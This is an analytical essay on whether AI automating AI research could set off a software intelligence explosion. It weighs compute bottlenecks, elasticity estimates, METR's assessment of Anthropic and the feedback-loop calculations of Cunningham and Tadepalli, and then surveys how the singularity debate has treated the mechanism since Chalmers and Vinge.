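In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers in AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more it should have increased its compute per employee in response.

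They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages go up 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if the figure is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Their estimate was 2.58, so a software explosion looked possible.

They then allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the leading models. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

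A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. Since 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity is 2, and the company seems to substitute machines for people readily. But suppose its training runs have also grown 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment now takes 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much, yet the company still runs the same number per employee. Measured by the number of experiments, the elasticity is 0, presumably because the company has no substitute for them.

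Better software would not relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, each experiment needs less compute, but the company can also train a better leading model, and an experiment at a hundredth of that model's scale still needs a hundredth of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu show that, under such a shortage, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI. They think this is implausible.

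The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The figure of 90 per cent for experiments implies a ratio of nine to one for the same company and year, though the two sources may not count the same things. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

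The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the estimate fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The disagreement would matter less if researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. A study from XLab, the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, examined this by separating past inventions that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). Based on published results, it put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times and that of mixture-of-experts designs at 7 to 11 times, and classed both as dependent on compute. Two refinements that help at any scale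 gave gains of only about 1.7 times each.

Josephson, who worked on the study, concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. He guessed that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain.

The team also trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable numbers. They tried two compute-dependent changes to the way a model uses earlier words. These changes wasted compute in the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, but did almost no harm in the larger one, with gains of 0.93 and 0.96. A laboratory that tested them only on the smaller model would probably have dropped them. Still, neither gain reached 1 even in the larger model, which was only about twice the size of the smaller. The inventions that supposedly help at any scale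 also lost value, as the combined gain from three of them fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger. The team did not test mixture-of-experts designs or compare the transformer with older designs.

The study is therefore better evidence of the scale at which inventions help than of the scale at which people discover them. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments, and the transformer seems to be an example. By their figures, the basic version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train in 2017 and did at least as well as a rival that had used 23 times as many. That was a lot of computation then, but one H100 chip at full speed could now do it in about an hour. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, like the one xAI built in 2024, could repeat the run more than two million times a day.

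A more recent example is Muon, a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which the first run took 45 minutes. METR (2026) noted that developers later used Muon to train two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Small experiments can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 advice on network size and DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla work as evidence that extrapolation from very small runs already works, but the Chinchilla work corrected OpenAI's advice.

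### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought argues that a large AI workforce would find ways to economise on experiments. It could choose better ideas to test, run smaller tests, and stop hopeless ones early. Suppose one experiment in 100 now leads to an improvement. If better judgment raised this to one in 20, and researchers could abandon each failure a quarter of the way through, an improvement would take the equivalent of 5.75 full experiments instead of 100. If they could also learn as much from tests a tenth of the size, it would take the equivalent of 0.575, a reduction of about 174-fold. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how modest savings multiply. Once every experiment succeeds, however, only smaller experiments can bring further savings.

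Forethought adds that estimates from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck, because a washing-machine factory has no real equivalent to running a smaller experiment. The data behind those estimates also cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The estimates usually cover short periods too, and over longer ones firms find ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

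The economic estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. This is only a small set of guesses, but if the median is right, ρ cannot be as low as −0.4, because at that value even infinitely many superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by a factor of only 5.7.

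Forethought argues that software progress has not slowed even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. Josephson replied that leading companies now learn enough from mid-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, experiments that would have counted as enormous a few years earlier. New ideas could also be arriving more slowly despite steady software progress, since old ideas such as the transformer become more valuable as compute grows.

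Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. The table supports that conclusion a little less strongly, since the speed-up from a thousand times today's labour already ranges from 10 if ρ is −0.2 to 32 if ρ is 0. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

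Past inventions depended on scale, which seems to make this less likely. Forethought's later notes on the subject draw on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. By those figures, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the compute that companies actually used, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had been held at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the transformer.

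But the same dependence on scale could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new inventions possible, then progress at 10¹⁸ operations is a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10²⁷. Good ideas also become easier to recognise at larger scales. Forethought considers a scenario in which nobody discovered the transformer until 2026, and estimates that even a botched version might outperform the older design a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system limited to a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories do now. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found, so past dependence on scale justifies wide uncertainty in both directions.

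### More agents, more friction

A growing workforce could also run short of useful ways to divide the work. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but expects the resulting progress to look more linear than exponential. He thinks more of the effort is wasted as a company adds agents and compute.

He gives three reasons. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so each extra copy adds less. People will also keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, with the internal politics that involves.

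Lambert illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design for how much faster a job runs when many processors share it. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred agents finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. How much extra agents would speed up AI research depends on the fraction of it that has to happen in sequence, which Lambert does not estimate.

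The rest of Lambert's evidence is mostly personal experience. While he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, people had great hopes for automatic methods of designing networks, but these methods never changed his job. He observes that a researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, that some people can manage 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 tasks a day. This is persuasive about human managers. He expects AI managers to meet the same problem soon, but offers no test of that.

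Trammell (2026) makes a more formal version of the argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The usual growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and build on the results. At any moment, the available tools for dividing and combining work limit how many researchers can be useful.

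Those tools can improve too. If they improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the explosion happens as the usual models predict. If they lag somewhat, it happens more slowly, and if they lag a lot, growth speeds up but stays exponential. AIs doing research have some advantages here because they can share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model share its blind spots, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

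In July METR (2026) published a measurement relevant to Lambert's claim. It had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. METR estimated very roughly, from interviews with leading contributors, that each further 1 per cent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. The agents did best at the start and then levelled off. METR calculated that people become better value than an agent at a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its setup was wasteful.

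The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares those budgets with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest, and notes that METR did not test the newest models of the time, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The results support Lambert's view that spending more on the same agent brings diminishing returns, but they don't show that a better model would reach the same limit. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR rechecked them, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR also did not test how well a large team of agents would share the work.

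### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had already learned most of what they could from the existing data, and that they would now learn more from experiments. One proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. If those with a tenth of the compute find nearly as many, skill can replace experiments, and a large AI workforce could make rapid progress on existing chips. If discoveries fall in proportion to the budget, extra researchers will mostly be waiting for compute.

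Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which added agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating this with better coordination tools would provide the missing test of Lambert's argument by showing whether that point moves.

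Ho and Whitfill also want to separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, which Patel and Han have since done at small scale. If most progress comes from data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely, although AI systems may also learn to produce better data.

Their remaining proposal is to take methods that work in small training runs and test them in larger ones. If the best methods at small scale stay the best, companies can search with small runs and save large runs for the most promising methods. If the ranking keeps changing as runs get larger, they will need large experiments to find good methods, and a fixed stock of chips will limit their progress much sooner. Only a few companies could complete this test, because it requires training models as large as the leading ones.

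## How strongly AI now speeds up AI research

Until somebody runs those experiments, outsiders have to judge the feedback loop from the figures AI companies choose to publish. The best-known figure comes from an October 2026 securities filing, in which Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Code per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

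Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development under human supervision in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far each was automated. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual categories.

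*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection of the trend, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The result of extending the trend depends heavily on the curve used. A straight line through 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent the following February, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 92 per cent.

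OpenAI's nearest equivalent measures how long agents run. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. A workday is eight hours, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.

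This measures use, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's. OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But when an agent succeeded at a task that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had usually stepped in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

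### Why code is a poor measure

Suppose an engineer spends 30 per cent of the week writing code, and AI takes over 90 per cent of that writing without using any of the engineer's time. The same work now takes 73 per cent of a week, so the engineer's productivity rises by only 37 per cent. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that the gain would be less than twofold when AI writes 90 per cent of the code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code".

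The example slightly understates the speedup, because AI also helps with the rest of the week. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

Two studies of programmers show that the amount of code can grow much more than the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The extra code was therefore not obviously bad, but it may not have been worth much, since developers with a target to meet can split one change into two.

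Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match the extra coding either. Taken at face value, the figures for coding and releases imply that each release now involves more than twice as much coding as before.

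Anthropic's numbers are another reason for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier company figure, an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If the 45-fold figure for the third quarter measures the same thing, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, and no estimate of research progress shows a similar jump.

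The obvious alternative is a controlled trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without, but such trials have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still take part are probably the people AI helps least, so a trial would understate the effect. Surveys are easier to run, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In May METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and thought it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

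### The loop as a multiplication

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop must be to sustain itself. They describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If a bakery hires 1 per cent more bakers and bakes 0.5 per cent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.5. When one thing affects a second and the second affects a third, the elasticities multiply.

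Their loop has three links:

1. More research effort makes software more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this elasticity at 1. It plays the same part as *r* in the growth equation.
2. More efficient software makes models more capable. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. In their units the elasticity is 6.5.
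3. More capable models add to research effort. Nobody has measured this link well.

Progress accelerates without more chips or people if the three factors multiply to more than 1. With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third has to exceed 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

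Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

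At that rate, the factors in the loop multiply to 0.56. Doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by 48 per cent, but the next doubling would need twice as much research, so it would take 35 per cent longer. On these numbers, a software explosion would not sustain itself.

The estimate is an average, though, and the return is rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test of choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. The latest few points may already be worth more than 15 per cent each, even if the average is lower.

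Two choices matter a great deal here. One is which survey to believe. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12 times with the company's internal models. The other is how much researchers' own productivity contributes to research, given that experiments also need compute. If researchers account for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity only doubles the total. Putting these figures into the same formula gives a wide range of strengths for the loop, where anything above 1 sustains itself:

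| Gain reported by staff | If labour is all of research effort | Half | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 12 times | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The bottom row is probably too high, because the models behind the 12-fold reports are likely more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ramez Naam returned to the question in September in *Where's the intelligence explosion?* (2026) and concluded that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak. On the table's scale that is 0.1 to 0.2, close to the result for a two- or fourfold gain with a labour share of a half or a third. His conclusion is considerably more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, but ordinary differences in the inputs can produce a gap that large.

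They are also enough to reverse the answer. Anson Ho more recently judged that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the first elasticity from 1 to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that extra effort has produced only somewhat faster progress, the return to research is lower than it looks.

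Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration either. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that part came to need no compute, overall efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, and they think AI may improve quickly at work a computer can check and more slowly at everything else.

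However, their threshold assumes a fixed stock of chips, while real companies buy more as they earn more. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This feedback loop between revenue and chips could speed up progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

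### A more favourable calculation

*Efficiency vs Capability*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, came out six weeks later and reached a more favourable result. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under such models, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

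In his model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing. An explosion requires both to rise quickly.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that still need people limit how much research can speed up. Under his central assumption about how well one task can make up for another, an AI that could do half the tasks could never speed research up more than about sixfold, however efficient it became. At 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing over more tasks, and the total amount of work AI can do stays fixed.

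Each condition can be expressed as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and found that it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling required.

Capability was harder to measure, because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He credited 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He looked at how long people took to do the 96 tasks in METR's test, and assumed that research work has a similar mix of long and short tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. These figures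 give a ratio of 3.45.

Both point estimates meet their conditions, but neither result is secure. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty. Explosions occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

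The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. METR's tasks are ones a person could finish while being timed, and choosing a research direction is not much like that. In OpenAI's data, researchers handed planning to agents less than any other work. The model also omits experimental compute, which may be the most serious bottleneck. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the paper as an account of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion.

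### What the two calculations disagree about

The two papers use much the same data to estimate the return to research and get almost identical figures, 1 and 1.07. They differ over how much research AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues use what staff said about the models of early 2026, when AI was doing a limited share of the work. Tadepalli considers the long run, assuming AI keeps taking over tasks at its recent pace. AI then does nearly all the research, so doubling its efficiency nearly doubles research effort. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, doubling efficiency today adds only 48 per cent to research effort.

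Both calculations could be right, because the loop may have been too weak to sustain itself in early 2026 and still be on course to become strong enough. Someone who expects AI to get stuck on the last and hardest parts of research has good reason to prefer the first calculation, and someone who expects automation to continue smoothly will prefer the second.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to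 October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Its estimate is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

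Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason through problems. People invented that method, so a doubling in pace is weak evidence by itself that AI is speeding up AI research. The case depends on METR's reasons for crediting AI. Globaia, summarising the assessment, says METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR put it, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

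Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much researchers' productivity has risen. Capabilities depend on compute as well as software, so if only software progress sped up, it must have sped up more than twofold, perhaps up to threefold. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two count equally, researchers' productivity must have risen by the square of the software speedup, or four- to ninefold. Because new ideas also get harder to find, she estimates the increase at about tenfold today.

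She notes that this closely matches the 12-fold gain that staff report, but the match is less impressive than it looks because her answer depends on the equal split. If researchers count for a third, the productivity gain has to be the cube of the acceleration, or 8- to 27-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. She is still right that a modest acceleration in the models implies a much larger one in the work of the people building them.

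Even a true doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's computing power has also been growing, and a loop below the threshold can still raise the pace while other inputs grow. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace even if those inputs stopped growing. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

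### Preparing for an explosion and measuring one

The case for preparing for an intelligence explosion does not depend on AI already speeding up AI research enough to cause one. Chan and colleagues base their case on the millions of expert AI researchers that a single company might one day run, and they think an explosion is likely enough that governments and companies should prepare for it. Once an explosion had begun, there would be little time to build safeguards.

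Forecasters may have underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, the speed-up at one leading company is already well above that. OpenAI is trying to automate its own research but says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there.

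People on different sides of the argument want much the same information. Tadepalli wants to know how fast leading models are becoming more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues ask for that too, along with the training compute of models released since 2024, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They would also like companies to test how much more productive researchers become when they switch to a slightly better model, which would provide the missing direct evidence of how model improvements affect research productivity. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

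Companies already have much of this information, but a figure such as the efficiency gain from a new training method is useful to competitors as well as to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what can happen when a company decides how to summarise its own evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the company thought it plausible that the factor was already more than 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

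## What the debate has discussed, and why

By late 2026, the debate about an intelligence explosion covered growth rates, elasticities and redacted evidence from inside an AI company, and was not limited to Moore's law. But the complaint that the debate neglects software is much older, and it is partly about how much attention software gets compared with other topics. A few good papers on self-improving programs don't answer that complaint if the rest of the debate was about immortality.

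### Chalmers and his commentators

Chalmers's 2010 article runs to 59 pages in three parts. In his *Introduction* to the journal issues he edited on the article, Awret (2012) describes the parts as the likelihood of a singularity, ways of making it turn out well, and the place of people afterwards. The second and third parts are therefore about consequences. The last part discusses, among other things, whether a person copied into a computer would be conscious and would still be the same person.

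In the part on likelihood, Chalmers agreed with Lanier about software. He thought the history of AI showed that the biggest obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and wrote that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". He therefore distrusted forecasts that extended hardware trends, such as Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky had since abandoned. But he did not describe the missing algorithms. He named direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as methods that designers might be able to keep improving, and his argument required only one of them to work.

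The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article. In his reply, Chalmers counted roughly what each was mainly about:

| Main subject | Articles |
|---|---|
| Whether there will be human-level AI or a singularity | 12 |
| How to manage a singularity | 3 |
| What a singularity would be like and what it would lead to | 3 |
| Consciousness | 3 |
| Personal identity | 3 |
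| Links with science fiction and theology | 2 |

Twelve of the articles, nearly half, were about whether the forecast is true, so speculation about life inside computers did not dominate the discussion. However, few of the 12 were about software. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain does not compute. The physicist Frank Tipler derived the singularity from the behaviour of a contracting universe, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that if a singularity is likely, we are probably already living in a simulation.

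Judging by Awret's and Chalmers's summaries, only four of the 26 focused on whether one machine could design a better one. Schmidhuber pointed to existing work on self-improving programs, and McDermott doubted that anyone could keep extending a method of building AI. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander expected gains in intelligence to bring smaller and smaller gains in design ability. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer could never create a machine belonging to a more powerful mathematical class.

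Four in 26 is about 15 per cent, which is low for the question on which an intelligence explosion depends most. The sample is slanted, though, because the article has long sections about consciousness and appeared in a journal on that subject, so people commenting on it would naturally write about consciousness.

The skeptics also neglected the mechanism. Chalmers had set out his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. By his count, seven commentators rejected the conclusion outright, but only three of them engaged with the premises in detail.

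### Eden's account of the controversy

Eden (2016) described a wider group of writers in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank called the Sapience Project. The project organised conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010, then invited almost everyone who had studied it to contribute to a book. The book came out in 2013, with a short rebuttal after each essay.

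Eden reports that by 2009 the project's enquiry had produced no satisfying results, because it was unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. Some writers meant machines that surpass people, while others meant people who enhance themselves with technology, and newspapers confused the two. Films added armies of killer robots, an idea that careful writers had taken pains to reject, and critics then attacked the films. People also spent much effort arguing about whether the subject deserved discussion.

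Eden's report ends with eight conclusions and three open questions: whether people can control AI, whether to expect superhuman machines or enhanced humans, and whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. None of these questions is about how a program would improve itself. The book did include essays on learning programs and on the plausibility of an intelligence explosion, but by 2016 Eden did not count self-improvement among the questions that most needed settling.

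The most direct evidence for the complaint comes from Vinge. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) report that in 1983 he was more certain of the singularity than of the process that would produce it. He wrote that this process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". But ten years later he described possible mechanisms, including an intelligence explosion and the competition that would drive people to cause one.

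### Early models of the mechanism

Some people were working on the mechanism all along. Chalmers credits Ray Solomonoff's 1985 article *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* with the argument that machines able to design faster processors would then design the next ones more quickly. Solomonoff also considered the effects of rapid growth in the population of artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues base their case on the same idea 41 years later. The article's subtitle was *Reflections on Social Effects*, so Solomonoff evidently thought he could address both the mechanism and its consequences.

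In a short note of 1999, Hans Moravec reduced the argument to two equations. Let *W* be the world's knowledge and *V* the speed of its computers, and suppose that speed rises exponentially with knowledge, so that *V* = *e*^*W*. While people do the research, knowledge grows at a steady rate and computers get exponentially faster, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate equal to their speed:

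d*W*/d*t* = *V*

The solution is *V* = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which speed becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it.

By 2010 there were enough models of this kind for Anders Sandberg to survey them. They ranged from rough sketches to detailed models of economic growth, and he found that even slightly increasing returns tended to produce radical growth. Fisher and Severini cite Sandberg for nine overlapping ideas of what a singularity is, which helps explain why Eden had difficulty working out what people were arguing about.

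Schmidhuber was therefore right that philosophers and futurists were overlooking existing work, but reading it might not have settled much. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine remained impractical. Moravec assumed that computers can do the research and calculated how fast it would then go. His equations include a symbol for knowledge but nothing about what anyone would need to know, and Kurzweil's model has the same omission.

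### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The economics blogger Noah Smith now has the opposite complaint. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he wrote in November that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on self-improvement. People argue about whether it is near and whether to slow AI development to prevent an explosion. He is increasingly skeptical that this is the right discussion to have.

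The arguments he summarises, including Naam's and Patel's, are about whether improvement will accelerate. He also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Smith's evidence is what one well-connected person hears in San Francisco, where the AI companies are, so it may not reflect interest elsewhere. But the interest has spread. In September, Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, explained in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* how a series of incidents and warnings had moved self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

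Longer works often give more space to consequences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has one heading for progress in AI capabilities, one for AI matching human thought, and ten for the challenges that might follow, from an AI takeover to the government of space. This is weak evidence of neglect, because its publisher, Forethought, also published Eth and Davidson's calculations about software that year and may have divided the subject between the two papers.

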